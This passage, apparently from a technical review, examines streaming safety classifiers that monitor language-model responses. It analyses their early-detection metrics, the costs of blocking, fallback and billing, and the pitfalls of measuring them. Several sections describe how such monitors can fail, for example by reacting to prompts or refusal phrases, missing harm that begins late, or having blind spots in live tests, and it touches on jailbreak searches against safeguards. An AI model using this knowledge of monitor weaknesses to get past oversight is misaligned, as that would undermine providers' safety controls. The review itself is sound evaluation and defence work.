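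At the end of a sentence, the classifier has more to judge than it does mid-clause, but the rest of the response is still missing. Yu and colleagues therefore trained it on partial responses as well as complete ones, with extra examples from around the first unsafe sentence. On WildGuardTest, this raised the share of harmful responses it flagged within two sentences from 61.3 to 88.7 per cent. They argue that the training did more than lower the threshold for flagging, because detection also improved later in the responses. But a lower threshold would also improve later detection, and they don't report false positives for the version trained without partial responses.

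Across five test sets, SentGuard flagged an average of 90.5 per cent of harmful responses within two sentences. It stopped 7.4 per cent of the harmless ones at some point.

### Whether early detection means reading the response

A classifier that decides from the prompt will look fast. Li and colleagues report that the Streaming Content Monitor matches full-response detection after reading 18 per cent of a response on average. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses, was between 95.6 and 97.9, depending on its size. A rule that flagged every response to a harmful prompt would score only about 78 on their full dataset, so the classifier can't be relying on the prompt alone.

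The Streaming Content Monitor might need to recognise little more than a refusal, which usually shows in the first few words. The harmless responses to harmful prompts came from the WildGuard data, where Feng and colleagues found that 82 per cent of such responses were refusals. If the same share applies here, a rule that flagged every response to a harmful prompt except refusals would have a macro F1 of about 96, the same as the smallest version of the monitor. The larger versions score one or two points more, so they probably use something else as well.

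Before filtering, about 5,700 of the 14,064 harmful responses came from a language model without safety training, and that model wrote none of the harmless responses. A classifier could therefore predict the label partly from the model's style rather than from harmful content.

All 813 responses in StreamGuard's timing test are harmful, so a classifier that flagged everything at the first token would be on time in every case. In 91 per cent of the responses, the marked sentence is the first one, which leaves little harmless text that could be flagged too early. Kavumba and colleagues therefore also report false positives on XSTest-Response. Their smallest classifier, with 0.3 billion parameters, was on time for 91.3 per cent of the harmful responses, nearly as often as the 8-billion-parameter version. But it wrongly flagged 11.6 per cent of the harmless responses in XSTest-Response, compared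 with 4.5 per cent for the larger version, a difference that can't be measured with the timing test alone.

StreamGuard's training also makes the prompt informative by design. The researchers generated continuations only for unsafe prompts, because only those had unsafe responses in their data. At the start of a response, the training target is essentially how often the four models comply with the prompt. StreamGuard can therefore legitimately use the prompt to forecast, but it is then judging text that hasn't been written yet.

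For SentGuard, the percentages look more impressive than the underlying counts. Yu and colleagues report the share of each response that the classifier read before its first flag and the number of tokens saved by stopping there. Together, these give rough values for the average length and the number of tokens read:

| Test set | Average length, in tokens | Share read | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
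| BeaverTails | 87 | 26.7% | 23 |
| SafeRLHF | 111 | 18.7% | 21 |
| StreamSafe | 180 | 9.0% | 16 |
| XSTest | 273 | 7.2% | 20 |
| WildGuardTest | 473 | 4.7% | 22 |

SentGuard fires after about 20 tokens whether the response is short or long. This is correct if most of the harm starts in the first two sentences, but otherwise the classifier is firing before the harm starts. StreamSafe has labels for each sentence, so the researchers could have measured how far from the start of the harm the classifier fires, but they count sentences from the start of the response.

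There is some evidence that SentGuard does more than judge the prompt. Its training data includes safe and unsafe responses to the same or similar requests, and it flagged only 4.5 per cent of the harmless responses in WildGuardTest, many of which answer harmful prompts. Its results on the harmful responses in that set are harder to explain. It flagged 94.4 per cent of them within six sentences, but its F1 of 80.0 on complete responses implies that it caught at most about 82 per cent of them. Unless the two evaluations treated "uncertain" verdicts differently, it must have flagged at least one in eight harmful responses while they were incomplete and passed them once they were finished.

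Wang and colleagues include a direct control, a classifier that sees only the prompt. With GPT-4o as the protected model, the prompt-only version of Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters blocked 26.2 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 28.4 per cent for the token-by-token version of the same size. Reading the response as it appeared did not, on average, reduce refusals of harmless requests, but it lowered the success rate of attacks from 55.7 per cent to 17.2 per cent.

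Every early-detection score should be reported with a prompt-only baseline, and preferably a second baseline that also recognises refusals. Matched pairs are a stronger control, because the classifier has to let the harmless response in each pair finish. A tester could also delay the harmful passage by putting, say, 40 harmless tokens in front of it. A classifier that reacts to the passage should then fire about 40 tokens later, while one that reacts to the prompt will fire where it did before. Calibration is a better check for a forecaster, which may rightly fire early. About 80 per cent of the prefixes it scores at 0.8 should turn harmful when the provider's own model continues them.

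### What late detection costs

HaloGuard 2.0 shows that learning to wait for the evidence can make a classifier worse at everything else. In an earlier round of development, Lenin and colleagues compared the model trained on the corrective twins with an equal average of that model and the first-phase classifier:

| | Onset recall | Average F1 on six test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average of the two models | 47.6% | 81.0 |
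| Corrective model alone | 72.6% | 76.3 |

Onset recall apparently measures how often the classifier catches a response that turns harmful partway through, once the harm has begun. The corrective model gained 25 percentage points in onset recall but lost 4.7 points of F1. By this measure, the averaged model missed more than half of the harm that started late. Lenin and colleagues suggest that a provider that cares more about catching harm early might give the corrective model more weight in the average.

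The size of the trade-off between the two goals is uncertain. The test responses came from the same pipeline as the corrective data, which probably inflates the corrective model's recall. Both models used the same decision rule, but the corrective model's scores are closer together, so thresholds chosen for it might have reduced F1 less. Lenin and colleagues do not report how often either model flagged the harmless twins in this comparison, so some of the 25 points could come from a classifier simply flagging this kind of text more often.

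## The cost of blocked responses and the errors they bring into measurement

When a classifier stops a response midway, the computing used to generate the text is wasted, and the longer the classifier waits for evidence, the more is wasted. The user still wants an answer, so some services send the blocked request to another model, which is called fallback. Blocking also leaves gaps in a provider's records, because the provider can't see how the stopped responses would have ended.

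### What an average request costs

Let the cost of one complete response from the main model be 1. Suppose the classifier blocks a share b of requests, the main model has spent a fraction p of its usual cost by the time of the block, and the fallback answer costs c. The expected cost per request is then

(1 − b) + b(p + c)

With illustrative values of b = 0.2, p = 0.4 and c = 0.5, this comes to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. Counting only the attempt that produced the final answer gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, which omits the 0.08 cost of the discarded text.

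Blocking saves a little money in this example because the fallback model is cheap. It stops saving money once p + c exceeds 1. If the fallback model cost as much as the main one, the expected cost would be 1.08.

The fraction p is rarely zero, even when the block comes before the first word. A model has to process the prompt before it can write anything, so the service has already done that computation unless it waits for the prompt to be classified before starting the model. In a long conversation with short answers, processing the prompt may be most of the computation.

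The cost of the fallback also depends on whether the second model starts again. Anthropic's fallback model continues from the partial text when the service streams the response, but answers without seeing that text when the service delivers the response in one piece. If we ignore the cost of reading the partial text, continuing would cut c in the example from 0.5 to 0.3 and the expected cost to 0.94.

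A general service would rarely block as many as one request in five. In the latest system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the classifiers flagged 0.05 per cent of live traffic, so b was 0.0005. With that b and the same p, the discarded text would account for only 0.02 per cent of the main model's computing. That share could be much higher for a company whose customers work mostly in biology or computer security.

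### Screening all the traffic

The formula leaves out the expense of running the classifier, which checks every request whether or not it blocks anything. For ordinary traffic, this is the larger expense. Lenin and colleagues report that HaloGuard 2.0 takes 0.37 milliseconds per token per stream when it monitors 64 responses at once on one H100, a processor widely used for AI. If that figure is each token's share of the processor's time, one H100 can check about 2,700 tokens per second, or about 42 for each of the 64 responses.

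A cascade lowers the cost in the same way as OpenAI's two-tier monitor for biology, by running an expensive classifier only on what a cheap one flags. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems:

| System | Classifier cost (older arrangement = 100) | Traffic that reaches the expensive classifier | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older arrangement, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | all | 0.073% |
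| Exchange classifier | 150 | all | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | about 10% | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then classifier | 3.5 | about 5.5% | 0.050% |

In the two-stage cascade, the first classifier costs about a third as much to run as the second. If running the second on all traffic would cost 1, the cascade costs 0.33 for the first stage and 0.10 for the second. The first stage therefore accounts for about 77 per cent of the total, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Sending fewer exchanges to the second classifier would have saved little more.

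They replaced the first stage with an activation probe. They estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines both scores, expressed as log-odds:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

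Suppose the probe gives a score of 3, which means a 95 per cent probability of harm, and the external classifier gives −4, which means about 2 per cent. The combined score is −0.15, or 46 per cent, so a confident classifier can offset most of a high score from the probe. On attacks collected from red teaming, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. This lower agreement is an advantage if either the probe or the classifier has learned a shortcut that the other has not. However, the two were trained on much the same data, and the comparison does not show which features either relies on.

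The paper's headline figure, a 40-fold reduction in compute, is relative to the exchange classifier, which used the most compute of the four systems (150 / 3.5 ≈ 43). Compared with the arrangement Anthropic had used before, the reduction is about 29-fold (100 / 3.5). Some of the reduction also came from changes unrelated to cascades. The two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but a newer second-stage classifier and a more efficient pipeline would have reduced compute threefold on their own.

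Cunningham and colleagues also report a 100-fold reduction in compute in an experiment on stored exchanges, compared with running the second-stage classifier on every exchange. Since that classifier uses nearly all the compute, this figure implies that the probe escalated only about 1 per cent of exchanges. On live traffic it escalated 5.5 per cent, which limits the reduction to about 18-fold.

According to Anthropic's post about the new system, the first generation of classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the model's own computing, and the new system would add roughly 1 per cent on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The percentage depends on the model as well as the classifier, because the same check adds proportionally less to a model that needs more computing.

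The post also reports that refusals fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. The 0.38 per cent figure comes from the trial Sharma and colleagues described in 2025. In the 2026 comparison, the older arrangement refused 0.073 per cent, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The systems protected different models at different times, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the system itself.

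Cunningham and colleagues' figures for added computing appear to cover only the classifiers. The paper mentions neither the tokens that the main model writes before a block nor reruns on another model. Even if every blocked response were almost finished and the rerun took as much computing as the original, a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent would add only 0.05 per cent to the model's computing, compared with about 1 per cent for the classifiers. For a service that blocked 20 per cent of its requests, the blocked responses and reruns could add another 20 per cent.

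### Who pays for a blocked response

In late 2026, when a classifier stopped a response midway, Anthropic charged the customer for the prompt and the text already written. If the block came before any output, Anthropic charged when the refusal category was biology, help with competing AI models, or requests to reproduce the model's reasoning. It didn't charge when the category was cybersecurity or general harms, or when the refusal had no category. Every declined request counted against the customer's rate limit.

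Anthropic says it charges for refusals in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Someone looking for a jailbreak may send thousands of variations and learn something from each refusal, and most of that search would be free if Anthropic didn't charge for refusals.

In 2025, when Claude Opus 4.1 was current, Anthropic already charged for output up to the point of refusal. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) stated in June 2026 that a block before any output was free on all production models. By September, Anthropic was charging for blocks in the three categories, which it described as having "low volumes of false positives".

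A low volume can still go with a high rate, as these invented numbers show:

| | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 1,000 | 80 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 9,000 | 20 |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 8% |
| Share of blocks that are wrong | 10% | 80% |

Biology has far fewer false positives than the other domain, but a biologist here is 80 times as likely to encounter one. Four out of five biology refusals that the provider charges for are mistakes.

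In the June guide, Bricken and colleagues described the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 as "deliberately conservative" and said the model would launch with fallback on every topic related to biology and cybersecurity. A classifier that blocks a whole topic will stop a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic may have narrowed the classifier since then, but it gives no false positive rates, and a brief search turned up no outside check.

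The cost to a wrongly blocked customer depends partly on the prompt cache, which stores the model's work on the earlier part of a conversation for reuse. Reading from the cache costs 10 per cent of the normal input price. A second model that takes over after a block can't use the first model's cache, so it has to build its own, which costs 125 or 200 per cent of the normal price, depending on how long the cache lasts. Anthropic offers a fallback credit that lets the customer switch at the cache-read price.

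Suppose the first model has already cached a conversation of 100,000 tokens, and the classifier then wrongly blocks a request before any output. A biologist pays the equivalent of 10,000 tokens for the refusal and, with the credit, another 10,000 for the fallback model to read the conversation. A security engineer pays only for the fallback model's reading. Without the credit, that reading would cost either of them the equivalent of at least 125,000 tokens, so losing the credit would cost much more than the refusal.

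Developers who write their own retry code can easily lose the credit. According to AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*, which covers Amazon's cloud platform, the developer must use it within five minutes and resend the instructions, messages and tool definitions unchanged. Refusals from Claude Haiku 5.5 and refusals in batch jobs carry no credit, according to Anthropic's guide. Anthropic's built-in fallback applies the credit automatically.

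Charging may deter some attackers, but it affects users unevenly. An attacker using short prompts pays very little for each attempt, while an agent doing legitimate laboratory work may send a long history with every request. The rate limit already slows attackers who send many requests, whatever their length. But jailbreak prompts can be long too, and an attacker needs many more attempts than a legitimate user. Anthropic does not report whether attacks fell after it began charging.

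Other companies have different billing rules. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* distinguishes blocked prompts from blocked responses. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Plan to manage costs for Azure OpenAI Service* bases the charge on whether the service did any processing, and lists a content filter error as an example of a request that is still charged. A later version keeps this rule.

| | Block before any output | Block after output has begun |
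|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Charge in three categories, otherwise free | Charge for the prompt and the text written so far |
| AWS, Bedrock Guardrails | Charge for the classifier's check only | Charge for the checks and for the model's work |
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI | Charge if the service did any processing | Charge |

Only Anthropic varies its charge with the expected number of classifier mistakes, at least when a response is blocked before any output. Once the model has started writing, all three providers charge for the work done, even if the classifier blocked the response by mistake.

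The same brief search found no official rule from OpenAI or Google. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro charges tokens for safety-rejected requests*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user wrote that blocked requests had been free with Gemini 3 Pro. According to the user, the service now adds a hidden safety instruction to requests to the newer model, the model reasons before refusing, and the customer pays for all of it. This is one customer's account, and the explanation may be a guess because users supposedly can't see the instruction.

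### What the flag rate leaves open

Blocking also makes it harder to measure how often a classifier is wrong. A reviewer can read a finished response in full and decide whether the classifier should have allowed it. But if the classifier stops a response after 40 harmless tokens, the reviewer can't tell whether the next sentence would have been dangerous or a safety warning. Labelling the fragment harmless would count the block as a false positive even if the classifier had correctly predicted that dangerous content would follow, while labelling it from the prompt would reintroduce the shortcut that matched pairs expose.

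What a provider can always count is the number of blocks. A flag rate of 0.05 per cent means 500 blocks per million responses, but very different classifiers could produce it. The counts below are again invented:

| Per million responses | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blocked | 500 | 90 |
| Harmless, blocked | 0 | 400 |
| Harmful, let through | 4,500 | 10 |
| Flag rate | 0.05% | 0.05% |
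| Share of blocks that are wrong | 0% | 82% |
| Miss rate | 90% | 10% |

The flag rates of classifiers A and B are equal to two decimal places, but the classifiers make different errors. Classifier A never blocks a harmless response but misses nearly all the harmful ones, while classifier B catches most of the harmful responses, but four out of five responses it blocks are harmless.

The flag rate sets an upper limit on false positives. With 500 blocks per million, no more than about 0.05 per cent of harmless responses can have been blocked. Anthropic's post describes 0.05 per cent as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", as if every block were an error. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the proportion of all queries refused, which would include any harmful ones.

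Even a low limit applies only to the average over all users. If 1 per cent of the traffic is about biology and all of classifier B's 400 mistakes occur there, the classifier blocks about 4 per cent of harmless biology requests. A classifier that reacts to topic words would concentrate its mistakes this way, and the overall flag rate would not show this.

The figure is also per request, not per task. An agent may send a hundred requests to finish one task. If each had an independent 0.05 per cent chance of being blocked, about 5 per cent of such tasks would have at least one blocked request. Blocks probably cluster in particular tasks, which would make the true share lower but leave the affected tasks with several blocks each.

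### Letting the responses finish

Shadow deployment avoids part of the problem. The provider runs the classifier on live traffic and records its verdicts without acting on them, so every response finishes and reviewers can judge the full text. For a streaming classifier, they can also compare the position of the first flag with the point where the disallowed content begins.

Cunningham and colleagues tested their final system in this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They report the flag rate and the share of traffic that the probe escalated, but not how many of the flagged responses were harmful, although the trial was well suited to measuring this.

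Estimating the share of flags that were wrong would not have taken many labels. If reviewers read 200 randomly chosen flagged responses and found 160 of them harmless, the estimate would be 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 74 to 86. Repeating this for each subject area would show where wrong flags are most common.

Misses are much harder to estimate. Classifier B lets through ten harmful responses per million, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged responses would have only about a one-in-ten chance of containing one. Concentrating on responses that scored just below the threshold would overlook harmful text that scored very low because of a refusal phrase or an unfamiliar format. These cases matter most for judging whether the classifier responds to content rather than wording.

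A shadow trial has other limits. A provider can't safely go a month without its existing protection against the most dangerous content. If an older classifier stays on, it cuts off some responses before the new one can process them in full, so the records still lack the full text of those responses. Users also behave differently when nothing is blocked. With blocking on, some would rephrase a refused question, some would give up, and attackers would adjust their methods, so the classifier would have different traffic to judge.

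A provider could also keep blocking responses but have the main model finish them out of the user's sight, so that a reviewer could label the complete text. Using the earlier value of p, finishing every blocked response at a flag rate of 0.05 per cent would add 0.0005 × 0.6, or 0.03 per cent, to the model's computing. Reviewers could then identify mistaken blocks without exposing users to harmful text, but they would learn nothing about harmful responses the classifier missed.

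### When two models produce one result

Fallback causes further errors for anyone who measures a service from outside. In Anthropic's system, the main token count covers only the attempt that produced the returned message. In one example from the guide, Claude Fable 5 declined a request and Claude Opus 4.8 then answered it. The main count lists 412 input and 264 output tokens. The declined attempt's 535 input tokens appear only in a separate record of all attempts. A researcher who adds up the main counts will get the opening example's 0.90 instead of 0.98.

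Refusals are also easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that they arrive as successful responses, so software that monitors error rates won't detect them. In a batch job, a refused item is marked as succeeded. An evaluation script that doesn't check for refusals may count an empty response as a wrong answer or, in a safety test, as good behaviour by the model.

A fallback can also affect the rest of a conversation. Anthropic's service records which model answered for about an hour and sends later requests in that conversation straight to it, if those requests allow fallback. This spares the customer a predictable refusal at every turn, but the original model doesn't run, so its classifier doesn't judge those turns. If the classifier blocks the third turn of a 20-turn conversation, it has blocked one of the three turns it judged. Dividing by all 20 turns would make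 it look much more lenient than it is.

The same feature could spoil a test of whether verdicts are stable. The service recognises a conversation by its opening content, so if a tester runs a conversation, gets a fallback and runs it again within the hour, the second run may go directly to the other model. The classifier would then seem to have changed its verdict, when it had not checked the second request at all. Testers can avoid this by leaving fallback off.

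Benchmark scores obtained with fallback mix the abilities of two models. Suppose the classifier blocks 20 per cent of the questions. The main model answers 90 per cent of the others correctly, and the fallback model gets 60 per cent of the blocked ones right. The score depends on how the tester treats the blocked questions:

| Treatment of blocked questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Use the fallback model's answer | 84% |
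| Count as wrong | 72% |
| Leave out | 90% |

All three scores can be useful. The first describes the results a customer would get with fallback, and the second the results without it. None measures how the main model alone would score on the full benchmark, which could be anywhere from 72 to 92 per cent, depending on how it would have done on the blocked questions. Leaving those questions out also changes what the test covers, because they are likely to come mostly from fields such as biology and security.

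Scores with fallback may also be hard to reproduce. By default, Anthropic chooses the fallback model according to the refusal category, and it can change that choice without any action by the developer. If the fallback model is overloaded or the customer has reached its rate limit, the service returns the refusal instead, so benchmark scores could be lower at busy times. A tester can keep the fallback model constant by naming it, and should report the share of questions that each model answered.

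### Live tests and replays

Sending harmful requests to a live service can give a misleading measure of its classifier, because the language model may decline on its own and leave the classifier nothing harmful to judge. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests for an answer in prose and 1,000 for an answer in a table. The model declines 950 of the first group and 800 of the second, leaving 50 harmful responses in prose and 200 in tables. If the classifier misses 10 per cent of each, 5 get through in prose and 20 in tables. The tester might conclude that the classifier is four times worse at catching harmful content in tables, though its miss rate is the same for both formats.

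A classifier's refusal can be hard to tell apart from the model's own. *Handle streaming refusals* states that a classifier's refusal carries a special stop signal, while the model's own refusal is ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that both kinds carry the signal and that the category identifies the classifier responsible. But some classifier refusals have no category, so a missing category doesn't show that the refusal came from the model. Testers therefore need to check how the particular model behaves.

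Blocking can even affect how many queries are counted as attacks. Cunningham and colleagues measured robustness as the number of serious breaches per thousand red-team queries, and included only queries from users whose requests the classifiers had refused more than 5 per cent of the time. This threshold was a sensible way to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes, but it makes the denominator depend on how strict the classifier is. A stricter classifier puts more users over the threshold, which adds their queries to the total and lowers the breach rate even if no additional attacks are stopped.

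Replaying stored responses avoids most of these problems. The tester collects finished responses, has them labelled, and feeds them to the classifier with their prompts, one token at a time. The classifier produces a score at every position, as it would in use. Because the text is fixed, the language model can't decline, and every classifier in a comparison judges the same material. The tester can save the scores and try different thresholds and stopping rules without rerunning anything. Tests with paraphrase sets, added refusals and matched pairs all use this method.

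Cunningham and colleagues compared activation probes in a replay of this kind. They filtered out refusals and used only exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data, so a classifier couldn't score well by recognising a particular person's methods. They also set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chat assistants. Otherwise, the strictest classifier would probably have looked best.

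Two choices may still make the results look better than they should. Cunningham and colleagues counted late flags as successful defences, which they acknowledge may understate how often attacks succeed. They also chose the weights for combining classifiers using the same exchanges they tested on. This probably matters little when combining the probe with the external classifier, since equal weights did almost as well.

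The usefulness of a replay depends on where the stored responses come from. If the service was blocking responses when they were stored, the most harmful ones may be missing their endings, which leaves the tester with the same gap as before. Stored attacks were also written to beat particular defences. People who attack a new classifier will look for its own weaknesses, and only live red teaming can show how long they take to find one. Live tests also cover the surrounding software, which a replay bypasses. To make the results of live tests easier to interpret, Lenin and colleagues run weekly attacks with both an input and an output classifier switched on, and trace each successful attack to the classifier that should have stopped it.

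To replay stored text through an activation probe, the tester first has to run it through the monitored model again to recreate the internal states that the probe reads. Cunningham and colleagues found that recomputing these states was faster than saving and reloading them. If a different model wrote the stored responses, the probe is judging text that the monitored model might never have produced, so its error rates may not carry over to live use.
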